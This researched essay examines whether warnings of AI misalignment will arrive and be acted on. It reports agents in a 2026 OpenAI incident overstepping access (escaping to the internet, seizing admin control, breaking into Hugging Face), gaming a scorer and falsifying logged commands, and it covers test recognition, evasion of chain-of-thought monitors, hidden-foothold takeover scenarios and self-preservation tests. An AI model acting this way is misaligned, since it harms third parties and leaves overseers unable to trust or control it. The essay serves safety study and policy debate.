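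The critic also gave numerical estimates for the possible warnings. The critic assumed that progress has no jumps, and that people have not solved the problem by the time AIs that could deliberately cause such harm are doing a lot of work.

- Some actual damage, mostly to reputation and trust, such as an assistant that lies about what it can do: 95%.
- Something comparable to a crime, such as an AI that embezzles money: 90%.
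- Major damage that would be huge news, such as an AI that secretly plans to blow up a building: 60%.
- An attempt to take over the world that fails: 20%.

The last figure leaves out attempts that other AIs defeat, on the grounds that people would already have lost meaningful control. The person who gave it was also doing little more than declining to rule the event out. If these estimates are right, someone waiting for a failed takeover before acting would probably never see one. They are one person's guesses from several years ago, but they show how two people can agree that warnings are coming and still prepare for different things.

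### When a model recognises the test

The earlier formula for the probability that a misaligned AI passes its tests assumed that each test was equally likely to expose it. That assumption fails if the AI can tell tests from real work. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models sometimes recognise tests and behave better when they do.

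A model can look safer simply because it has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations when it thinks it is doing real work, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, its testers see it misbehave in 1% of them. If the next version recognises 98%, they see misbehaviour in 0.1%. The company would report a tenfold improvement, although the model's conduct in real work had not changed.

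Researchers can try to get round the problem by looking inside the model. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos came across the answer key to a test it was taking. Anthropic was translating the model's internal activity into words, without the model knowing, and the translation showed it working out how to cover its tracks. Another time, Mythos broke out onto the internet and described how on public websites, apparently to show that it had succeeded. Mythos was too inconsistent about hiding its offences to resemble the patient schemer of the treacherous turn, but its behaviour is still good evidence that a model can knowingly break the rules.

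### Reading the model's reasoning

The easiest way to find out what a model is trying to do is to read its "chain of thought", the reasoning that current models write out before they answer. A company can train a model only on its results, not on its reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct reason to disguise what it writes there. A second AI then reads the reasoning and reports anything suspicious.

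OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only its actions and answers. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that if a company penalises a model's "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continues and the model hides its intent. A developer that uses the monitor to train its model may therefore lose the warning the monitor provides.

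The same thing can happen by accident. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives an example in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*. Suppose a monitor catches a model cheating in some training runs, and the company deletes those runs and continues training. Any cheating the monitor missed still earns a reward, so the model learns to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. She thinks companies should instead fix the tasks that reward cheating, and perhaps resume training from a point before the cheating began.

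In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and the company has to supervise many of those messages. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They have also become much smarter even when they don't write anything down. He thinks new methods might overcome these difficulties, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

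OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offers some evidence on the other side. It treats this weakness as reassuring, since a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily keep its plans out of it. Both statements can be true, because a model can be bad at something and still be improving. Together they suggest that the best time to catch a misaligned model by reading its reasoning is now, and that a clean result will be weaker evidence of safety each year.

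### The ten weeks before anyone understood

The Hugging Face break-in is the most complete case so far of AI agents misbehaving for weeks in a company that was equipped to notice. OpenAI's technical report traces it to training runs in May 2026. On 8 May an agent could not finish its task because it needed online files and had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through a shared server that supplied software to the agents, but failed. On 12 May another agent with a similar problem left a note on that server asking any other agent to upload the file it needed. By the next day other agents were finding such notes, and the server gradually became a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had intended.

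| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the shared server | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
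| 4–6 July | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Staff found that agents had control of it, took it offline and closed the routes they knew of. Those in charge of incident response did not see how much the messages mattered |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board once tests resumed, and found another way onto the internet | OpenAI's account records no alarm |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
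| 19–20 July | Agents running another model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator control at OpenAI | An alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and on 20 July staff connected it with Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

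The break-in came about six and a half weeks after the first internal sighting, and OpenAI understood what had happened almost eight weeks after that sighting. If AI ability doubles every four months by the time-horizon measure, it grows by nearly 40% in eight weeks. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

The technical part of detection mostly worked. A tool raised the alarm two weeks before the attack, and staff correctly identified the message board. But they misunderstood it as an oddity of one test, so it was not yet a usable warning. OpenAI says the monitoring of reasoning it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been enough time to stop a test, although it is easier to design an alarm for an event that has already happened.

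### What the agents were after

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research found when they investigated the period from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly alone in its own test environment, used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that would have worked on every task in the test. They then spent days working on ways to make the scoring system accept it.

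Those days of work were unnecessary. Cotra, one of the three investigators, explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents had read the published paper on the test and concluded that an AI would check how they had reached their answers. OpenAI's version had no such check. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn more about the scorer. The answers they got by cheating were correct. If they had known that nobody would check the method, they would probably have submitted those answers on the first day, and no outside company would have had a break-in to report. The warning came partly because the agents misjudged their situation, so the incident was a kind of sordid stumble.

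The agents also had little reason to be patient. Each had one task and a limited amount of computing, and its run ended when it submitted an answer, so its *q* in the formula above was close to zero. OpenAI had trained them to persist, and many of their tasks could not be done. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, which means an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

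Hubinger's critic had doubted that similar AIs would cooperate when each wanted its own success, but here the evidence favours Hubinger. Agents running two different models worked together, and a later model continued the work of earlier agents. Some gave up their own chances of success for the group. Cotra describes an agent with most of its budget left that agreed to end its run in an experiment useful only to the others, although it already believed the run was spoiled. But the agent that had invented this kind of experiment backed out when its own turn came, because it put the risk to its run above 10%. Similarity alone may not explain the cooperation, which nobody had intended. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it found that training had also reinforced the use of improvised channels by the model mainly responsible.

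The agents also left a trail when they cooperated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in language plain enough for investigators to follow. This supports Hubinger's premise but weakens his conclusion, because AIs that have to communicate to coordinate give people something to find. AIs similar enough to predict each other's actions without communicating would leave no such trail.

The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer, and learned to make the record show one command while they ran another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Cotra says at least 96 of the transcripts her team studied contained false commands, so the technique did reach records that people relied on. The investigators could recognise the deception because the agents discussed it openly in their written reasoning, which they did not tamper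 with.

### A failure of containment, or of aims

Some people blame the incident mainly on bad engineering. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and was fairly cautious about it. The test required hacking, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block it. The company had also given many agents a shared login to the same server and set them impossible tasks. OpenAI calls the case an outlier caused by a rare combination of events.

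The best evidence for this reading is an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. OpenAI gave models the same hacking test with the instructions and software that surround them in its ordinary products, and their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, customers have much less to fear from such a model than the break-in suggests.

A hundredfold reduction may still leave many cases. If 4% of agents would misbehave without the extra instructions, 0.04% would do so with them, or 400 in every million. The experiment also does not show where the tendency came from. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible, it found that agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where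 the reference program was stored, copied it, and received full credit.

Astral Codex Ten lists most of the mitigating facts and still calls the agents misaligned. In the standard thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them, and it too is only following instructions. Calling the agents misaligned seems right, because containment matters only when a system is trying to get past it, and these agents tried for weeks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company reached much the same view, concluding that alignment had failed as much as security had.

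In the wider dispute about timing, the incident supports the gradual view on one point. Capable agents with unintended aims acted early, did limited harm and left a record that people could study. But the company took about eight weeks to notice them, even though they made no effort to hide from its staff. The incident provides little evidence about agents that do try to hide, except that a company this slow would probably take even longer to notice them.

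### A foothold that nobody sees

Cotra draws the more worrying conclusion, saying on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" for a loss of control. The agents were capable enough to run ambitious projects over several days, yet seemed uninterested in hiding what they did from people. She doubts this combination will last, because companies may train later agents on human judgements of their work, which would give those agents reason to think about what people notice.

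The next step she fears is a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents that no human started or monitors, running on a company's own computers. The July agents had a task and a budget, and in the period she studied they lacked the permissions to start more copies of themselves. With those permissions, they could have launched helpers whose only job was to find better ways to cheat. The helpers would have had no tasks to submit and no deadlines, so their *q* in the formula would have been much higher. On this account, AI agents could become patient as a by-product of cheating, without having originally wanted to take over anything.

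Such a group might then grow with the company. It could recruit each new model as it arrived, or corrupt the data used to train it. It could also falsify the records that staff use to see what their systems are doing. Cotra thinks AI agents may already be able to set up a hidden foothold, and that if not, they probably will be within six months unless security improves dramatically. This estimate covers only the foothold. A takeover would also require the group to go unnoticed while the company handed more of its research to AI, and each month would give someone another chance to find it.

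She has reasons to think people might miss those chances. AI agents already make strange mistakes, so staff who found a false result would tend to blame sloppiness. Her team of three had six days and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts. She says the investigation had no protection against that model lying or leaving things out. If future models stop reasoning in English, investigators might have to ask one AI what another was doing, with no original text to check the answer against.

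Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that AIs built independently of the leading companies might be more willing to expose a conspiracy, the fifth of the critic's routes to a warning. Cotra was doubtful, because she expects freely available models to be much less capable than the models they would be watching. That leaves evidence an AI would find harder to edit, such as how much electricity and computing time a data centre uses. She imagines a foothold of 100 to 10,000 agents. In a company that runs a million agents, a thousand more would increase that use by only 0.1%.

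## Whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones

Suppose engineers catch a misaligned AI early, trace its behaviour to a fault in the training, correct the fault, and find that the retrained model behaves well. They then use the corrected method on more capable models, and eventually on one that could take over if it tried. The early failure helps prevent a takeover only if the method still works on that last model.

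In 2025 Barak published an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Yudkowsky and others argued with him in the comments. Most accepted that progress would be gradual, but they disagreed about how much people could learn from it.

### One gap or many small steps

Barak mainly objected that the book divides AIs into those too weak to kill everyone and those strong enough to do it. Abilities have so far grown smoothly, and an AI can be far better than people at one skill while it is still worse at another. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak suggests that people may recognise AGI only in retrospect, as they do with recessions. He therefore thinks people get more than one chance. People can learn from each generation which alignment methods keep working as models grow, and they can use the previous generation to help them deal with a new AI.

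Yudkowsky answered that the gap between Before and After remains however smoothly people cross it, and that a method has to work on both sides.

Barak took this to mean that survivable failures teach nothing about fatal ones. But he sees many stages between an AI tricked into leaking private data and an AI that could kill everyone. In the book's story, an AI called Sable turns against its makers during a 16-hour run on 200,000 chips. Barak does not believe an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after such a run.

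One critic called this a straw man, since Yudkowsky's side accepts that weaker AIs teach people something. In the critic's view, Barak wanted to study problems such as users talking a model out of its rules, and apply the lessons to a different problem, an AI that tries to take over once it is smart enough. The critic argued that anyone who wants to build superintelligence on that basis has to show that the lessons are very likely to carry over.

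Barak rejects this description. He sees a long series of problems, and people always generalise from all the earlier ones to the next. In his view, each model is slightly more capable than the last and people trust it with slightly more, so there is no single "game day" for which everything else was practice.

This reply is good if each problem differs from the previous one only in degree, but a small change in degree can create a new option. A bank clerk might handle slightly more money each year until one year the sum is large enough to steal and disappear with. Barak's answer is, in effect, that dishonest clerks usually steal small sums first.

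Computing power may also increase in larger steps than Shlegeris (2025) assumes. In his review of the book, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he finds the sudden increase in Sable's computing power somewhat implausible, because engineers would raise it gradually for practical reasons. A commenter asked what would happen if a company went from 20,000 chips to 200,000 and the worrying behaviour began at 40,000. If a model at 200,000 could hide that behaviour, the company would have skipped the range in which it was visible. Doubling the number of chips each time would make this less likely, but nobody knows whether doubling is a small enough step.

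### Whether a covert tendency would grow in plain sight

Barak's strongest argument is about aims. A takeover requires an AI that is both inclined to pursue its own aims covertly and able to win. He expects this inclination to change gradually from one generation to the next, so if alignment fails, people should see it growing. He thinks it is very unlikely to stay hidden, because a model would have to care only about taking over, identify with future models, and behave perfectly for several generations, and current AIs are not perfect at anything. There would also be many copies of each model, from several companies, and some would probably make a mistake.

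Barak's co-author on a paper about scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended aims, was among those who disagreed. The co-author expected the opposite trend, in which the observed rate of misbehaviour would fall to zero as models got better at recognising tests and companies trained away the misbehaviour they found, and everyone would take this for progress. Kokotajlo similarly argued that because tests catch only some kinds of misalignment, models could look better with each generation while the other kinds got worse.

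The disagreement is easier to see with numbers. If a model has a covert tendency in a fraction *m* of its tasks, and a fraction *s* of those cases show, then people observe misbehaviour at the rate

$$o=m\times s$$

In the table below, which uses invented figures, the tendency doubles with each generation, the visible share falls to a quarter, and companies give the models ten times as many tasks.

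| Generation | Covert tendency (*m*) | Share that shows (*s*) | Observed rate (*o*) | Tasks | Visible cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 1,000 | 8 |
| 2 | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 10,000 | 40 |
| 3 | 4% | 5% | 0.2% | 100,000 | 200 |
| 4 | 8% | 1.25% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 16% | about 0.3% | 0.05% | 10,000,000 | 5,000 |

A company that tracked the observed rate would report that misbehaviour had halved with each generation, even though the models' tendency to misbehave had doubled. But the public would see more and more incidents, as Barak expects. If the number of tasks only doubled with each generation, the number of visible cases would stay at 8. His prediction therefore depends on how fast companies put AI to work as well as on how well the models hide their misbehaviour. It also requires people to count incidents in real use.

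Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote up the investigation of the Hugging Face agents, described a harder case in the same comments. Suppose schemers can hide reliably once their ability reaches 50 on some scale, and can take over at 80. Researchers can then study schemers only below 50, but their methods have to work up to 80. The schemers just below 50 should be most like the dangerous ones, but they are also the hardest to catch, so a researcher who changes the training and no longer sees scheming can't tell whether the model has stopped scheming or learned to hide it. Greenblatt considers this case relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible. He generally agrees with Barak that people will probably be able to study schemers in advance, though he thinks the work could easily go badly. Among other things, he suggests creating schemers that don't share one another's goals, since they would be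 more willing to take risks or accept a deal.

Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study. He still expects useful results, even if they show that the problems get worse with scale and that nobody has a good solution.

Besides continuous progress, Barak's argument therefore requires that every generation show enough of the covert tendency and that the strongest AIs come from larger versions of today's methods. He acknowledges the second condition, and says that if superintelligence needs a different approach, people should expect it to arrive later. One critic replied that scaling and a different approach could both be viable at the same time, so a new method might arrive at any time.

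The critics' argument depends on an AI behaving in a new way once it can win, after earlier generations of AIs gave no useful sign of it. For that to happen, the AIs must either hide their aims very well or have an aim that leads to nothing bad until then, like that of Bostrom's AI before it thinks of the electrodes.

### How alike the two situations are

Another participant accepted Yudkowsky's point that situations where people can survive mistakes differ from those where they cannot, but asked whether the difference matters. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, and the two kinds of situation may likewise be similar in every respect that affects an AI's behaviour. The participant said that an argument as general as Yudkowsky's does not show that the risk of failure is high rather than low.

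The comparison also shows why this reply settles little. Gravity is the same in Australia as in America, but the mains voltage is about twice as high. Someone who understands electric motors knows that the voltage matters to an American food mixer and brings a transformer, while anyone else has to plug the mixer in and see what happens. Yudkowsky has identified a real difference, the option to win, but he has not shown that AIs trained by present methods will respond to it. His opponent is right that many differences turn out to be harmless, but that doesn't show that this one will be. To find out, people need either a theory of what drives an AI's choices or tests under conditions close to the real ones.

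Such tests are hard to arrange because the AI has to believe that it could really take over. In an example from the exchange, an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it makes an attempt once it believes the chance is 23%. Its makers lead it to overestimate its chances by five points, so it makes its attempt five days early, on day 18, when its true chance is 18%. They have exposed it by accepting that risk of losing control, and after they retrain it they will need to test whether the fix worked.

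*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes dealing with the problem during training by including decisions such as whether to evade human control, or how to run the world if given the chance, so that an AI would never have to extend its values to those choices unaided. The post warns that this could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. A comment on the post argues that test situations very unlike anything in training look fake. Even after such training, people would not know what the AI would do once it was convinced that the choice was real.

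Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares neglect other changes that will come before superintelligence. By then, people may have had powerful AI for some time, and researchers will be more used to AIs that take unintended actions with bad consequences. As he reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that none of this will affect the outcome. He disagrees, and would put most of the effort into using the opportunities that arise before then.

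One such opportunity, which commenters on his review discussed, is to develop AIs about as capable as top human experts, make sure they are trustworthy, and let them align slightly more capable successors, which then do the same. This would divide Yudkowsky's gap into smaller ones, much as Barak's series does. Even a commenter who thought the plan only moderately crazy compared it to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. A mistake in one generation could also pass to the next, because the AI checking the work would share that mistake.

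People need to learn enough before the first critical try, and whether they can depends partly on how long they have with each generation of systems. A slow takeoff therefore strengthens Barak's position, but his *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* says there will be no buffer between the arrival of an expert AI scientist and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes settings. If so, people would have to learn from these systems while already depending on them.

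### What is known about alignment training

A satisfactory theory of generalisation would settle whether lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones, but Pachocki says nobody has one. He calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment and thinks people are unlikely to develop such a theory soon, at least without the help of more powerful AI. For now, he considers being able to check alignment methods by experiment arguably even more important than the methods themselves. However, one of the main ways of checking, reading a model's reasoning, is becoming less reliable.

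His example is the Hugging Face break-in. The agents did not try to manipulate people into giving them access, but they crossed other boundaries and went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. Anyone who had tested them only for manipulation would have concluded that their training had carried over well.

Developers mainly use two kinds of alignment training, and Pachocki describes a weakness in each. The first rewards a model for acceptable behaviour while it learns to complete tasks. This can work very well in the average case, but it depends on which situations the training covers and how the model generalises to new ones. The second draws on what the model has learned from text, for instance by adding documents that encourage good values. A model trained this way may start with good intentions, but if developers then train it hard on very difficult objectives,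 it can learn to bend its principles to permit whatever achieves the goal.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the second method in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on invented documents that discuss the rules the models should follow and the reasons for them. In a small demonstration, they explained the same cheese preferences to one copy of a model in terms of affordability and to another in terms of American values. They then trained both copies on identical examples of those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper goods in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions in politics. Examples of good behaviour therefore do not by themselves determine how that behaviour will carry over to other areas.

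Their main experiment is closer to the question about takeover. The alignment training used simple conversations of one question and one answer. In the test, each model acted as a company's email agent and found out from its messages that the company might replace it. It could try to prevent this through harmful acts, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The table gives the average share of test runs in which two of Alibaba's Qwen models misbehaved.

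| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Alignment examples that include the model's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the rules, then alignment examples | 5% | 7% |

This is good evidence that alignment training on easy tasks can carry over to harder ones if the model also learns the reasons for its rules. The middle row is less encouraging, because the same standard method removed about three-tenths of the misbehaviour in one model and about three-quarters in its successor. Here the newer model responded better, but testing the method on only one of them would have given a poor prediction for the other.

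Li and colleagues also measured how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful actions, a weakness similar to the one Pachocki describes. The older model did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules added, and 2% with an explanation of the values behind the rules. The newer model's rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

These results do not cover the case on which Barak and his critics disagree. Both models are far weaker than the leading ones, the test was a scripted office scenario, and neither model had any prospect of taking over. The study also left open whether the benefit would survive intensive reasoning training. With enough ordinary alignment examples that included reasoning, the newer model did about as well without the extra documents as with them. Both versions then scored close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish them.

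A method that works just as well on stronger systems may still not be enough. One participant in the Barak exchange imagined two models whose aims were equally close to what people want. The weaker model does mostly helpful things, but the stronger one can take over, and does so because the small difference between its aims and people's is now worth acting on. A 5% misbehaviour rate is a great improvement in an email agent, but it would be alarming in a system that could act irreversibly.

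Companies also point to improvement from one model to the next. Barak cited Anthropic's 2025 claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was its most capable and most aligned model so far, and Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Barak's view predicts such announcements if alignment research is succeeding, but so does the view that models will get better at hiding misalignment.

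### Results that would move each side

Participants in the exchange named several findings that would change their minds, at least a little.

- One critic asked for almost no failures on alignment tasks that current models are already able to do. A model would never delete a programmer's whole codebase, for example, or lie in its written reasoning. The critic would also accept a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of the 2019 model. Either would make the critic more hopeful about present plans, though probably without changing the critic's overall view. Another participant warned that researchers who try to drive failure rates to zero will take every fall in the rate for progress. Understanding GPT-2 Small avoids this problem, since a model can't fake it by behaving well, but it would show little about how much larger models develop.
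- Kokotajlo did not expect to see an AI scheme against its company, take over its data centre or win its managers' trust, and then get caught. If he expected this to happen repeatedly before any AI could win, he would think people had several opportunities to learn how to control AIs of that strength. The lessons might still fail for stronger ones. The 2026 break-in was part of the way there, but those agents were not hiding from staff, so it supports Barak only modestly.
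- Barak said he would move towards Yudkowsky and Soares if AIs crossed a threshold and began to behave in a completely strategic way. A new method that reached any level of intelligence without more computing power would have the same effect. He also accepts that deception and collusion might grow faster than alignment methods improve. That would still fit his gradual view, but it would leave him less optimistic.

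Forecasts of how later models will behave would be better evidence than another model that scores well on familiar tests. A company could develop an alignment method on one model and, before training the next two, publish how often it expected each to misbehave on new kinds of task. It could also deliberately give some models hidden aims, to measure how much its tests miss. If the forecasts stayed accurate even when a model gained a new option, such as its first chance to influence the training of its successor, Barak's series of small steps would look much more reliable. If they were accurate for ordinary tasks but failed when a model gained such an option, his critics would have evidence for the kind of gap they describe, and it would come from models still too weak to take over.

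## Whether people act on warnings

Even if a misaligned AI fails early and the lessons apply to stronger systems, somebody still has to act on them in time. Suppose an incident reveals the danger twelve months before a takeover becomes impossible to prevent. If a legislature takes nine months to pass a law and companies take another six to comply, the law takes effect in practice three months too late. A company that could fix the problem itself in six weeks would have plenty of time.

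### Eight conditions for a warning that works

The 2026 essay on warning shots that helped define a usable warning sets eight conditions and checks several hypothetical disasters against them, including a pandemic that someone starts with a pathogen designed with AI's help.

| Condition | What it requires | An AI-caused pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Plausible. AI already lets more people attempt dangerous work on pathogens, and nobody can reliably safeguard a model that anyone can download |
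| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent something worse | Doubtful. A severe pandemic could overwhelm governments and hardly slow AI companies |
| Visceral | People feel its effects | Met |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough to be a shared moment | Met |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people had thought plausible | Met |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI played a real part | Probably not met |
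| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Probably not met |
| Ready response | A worked-out policy already has well-placed supporters | Depends on earlier preparation, so the essay does not judge it case by case |

Attribution would be hard even with the AI company's records. If the attacker used a model on a company's servers, the company could search for the conversations. But it may keep only those that its safeguards flagged as dangerous, and safeguards that failed to stop the attacker may not have flagged anything. The attacker could also divide the work among several accounts and models, or use a downloaded model that nobody monitors. A company that found the conversations might also prefer not to disclose them.

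Even if everyone blamed AI for the pandemic, they might not want less AI. Doctors would probably be using it to fight the disease, which would look like a reason to develop AI faster. Anyone who wanted the pandemic to lead to limits on AI would need a draft law and supporters in office before it began.

If an event has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it has about a 17% chance of meeting them all. Among ten such events, the chance that at least one meets all eight is 84%, which is reassuring if one expects many incidents. But people get used to incidents. If each event is half as likely to meet all eight conditions as the one before, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is only 30%.

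These numbers are invented, and the conditions are not really independent. A missing policy, for example, would prevent an appropriate response to every event in the series. The essay gives no overall probability. It concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response, so governments should not wait for one.

### Shrugs and wrong lessons

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a poor response for similar reasons. On If Anyone Builds It, they recall that around 2010 people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AIs have since done both in tests, and in August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the reaction as "a collective shrug". They think this happened partly because the first cases were the least worrying kind possible, in which AIs misbehaved in a small fraction of runs, in contrived experiments, and were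 perhaps only playing a role. After that, an AI trying a little harder to do the same things is no longer news.

They also point out that harm does not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not do a tenth of the damage. An AI too weak to be dangerous may be unable to do anything unambiguously alarming. One commentator, discussing Microsoft's Sydney chatbot, made the related point that people have to infer that an event is a "warning shot", since they can't observe it directly. Because nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, anyone who wants to can take it as proof that the danger is exaggerated.

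Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks, especially from gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more lethal or more infectious. After the pandemic, nobody could rule out a leak as the cause. Few scientists do the riskiest work, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it has brought negligible benefits, so a ban would have sacrificed little. Yet the research was still largely unrestricted worldwide in 2025, and the subject had become more partisan.

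The example is strong, but it doesn't show that people never respond. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note that by 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding such research. That is a response, though it came late and from only one country. COVID-19 also failed the attribution condition because its cause is disputed, and a disaster with an undisputed cause might have more effect.

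A disaster can also lead to a policy that has little to do with its cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think a small AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, if people in several governments were ready to push for one. But an AI company could use the same disaster just as easily to promote its own plan. If a terrorist tricked an AI into helping make a weapon, the company could say that a smarter AI would have seen through the trick.

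People also need to be able to diagnose what went wrong. NASA traced the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 to its probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies, by contrast, retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare, without knowing what caused it. OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face break-in and found a likely cause in the model's training, but it still can't trace the behaviour to a particular part of the model the way NASA could trace the fire to wiring.

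Yudkowsky and Soares advise people to prepare for warnings now and to act on the ones they already have. Preparation would help even if Yudkowsky and Soares are too pessimistic about the public, because an official who already has a draft law can push for it during a crisis that lasts only a few weeks.

### Whether it takes a disaster

The AI researcher David Krueger (2026) wrote in March, four months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the warning signs were "no longer subtle". He has since argued that governments can act without a disaster. In his experience of more than 15 years, concern about AI has kept growing, and very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks most people either aren't paying attention or don't understand the situation, and that public statements by experts and incidents that harm few people can help change both. Job losses could also create the political will to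 stop AI, even if no system escaped control.

More recently, he has argued that people compare AI with the wrong dangers. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster before regulating something, because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. If they understood this, he expects they would treat it as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. He thinks nuclear weapons are the best comparison, because governments recognised how destructive the bomb would be before anyone had set one off. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the details.

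The comparison shows that governments can take a weapon seriously on the basis of theory, but before the first explosion, governments that understood the theory responded by trying to build the bomb. The disarmament talks came after the bombs had destroyed two cities, and the talks failed. A government that became convinced of AI's power might likewise try to develop it before others do.

One reader objected that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional and change only after a visceral experience. The experience need not be real, the reader added, suggesting realistic scenarios, films and even a video game. Showing these to people would be an easy way to test Krueger's claim that they mainly lack understanding. If audiences understand the danger and still do not want their governments to act, something other than a lack of understanding is holding them back.

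### What the companies did

The Hugging Face break-in tested both views. It met some of the eight conditions unusually well. Nobody could seriously dispute the cause, because Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent system and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. It did much worse on visceral impact, because it didn't disrupt daily life for the public. The essay on warning shots compares two cyberattacks that differed in this respect. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, never touched the pipeline's controls, but it led to panic buying and queues for petrol, and many people remember it. Hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine did something technically harder, but it made little impression outside the security profession.

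One would therefore expect specialists to respond strongly and everyone else weakly, and that is roughly what happened. OpenAI says it immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. The company says its new security requirements have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

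In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. According to Fortune (2026), its largest planned frontier training runs remained on hold, while smaller ones continued. The break-in was one reason for these measures, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described them as part of a broader tightening of standards as its models became more capable. OpenAI has some reason to prefer that account, since it makes the company look careful, but it is plausible because OpenAI was already preparing to release a model with much stronger hacking abilities.

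The new controls did not prevent another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their test environments and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement, in which models train and take tests offline.

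This is a better use of a warning than retraining a model until its bad behaviour becomes rare, because OpenAI delayed valuable work to look for weaknesses it did not know about. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

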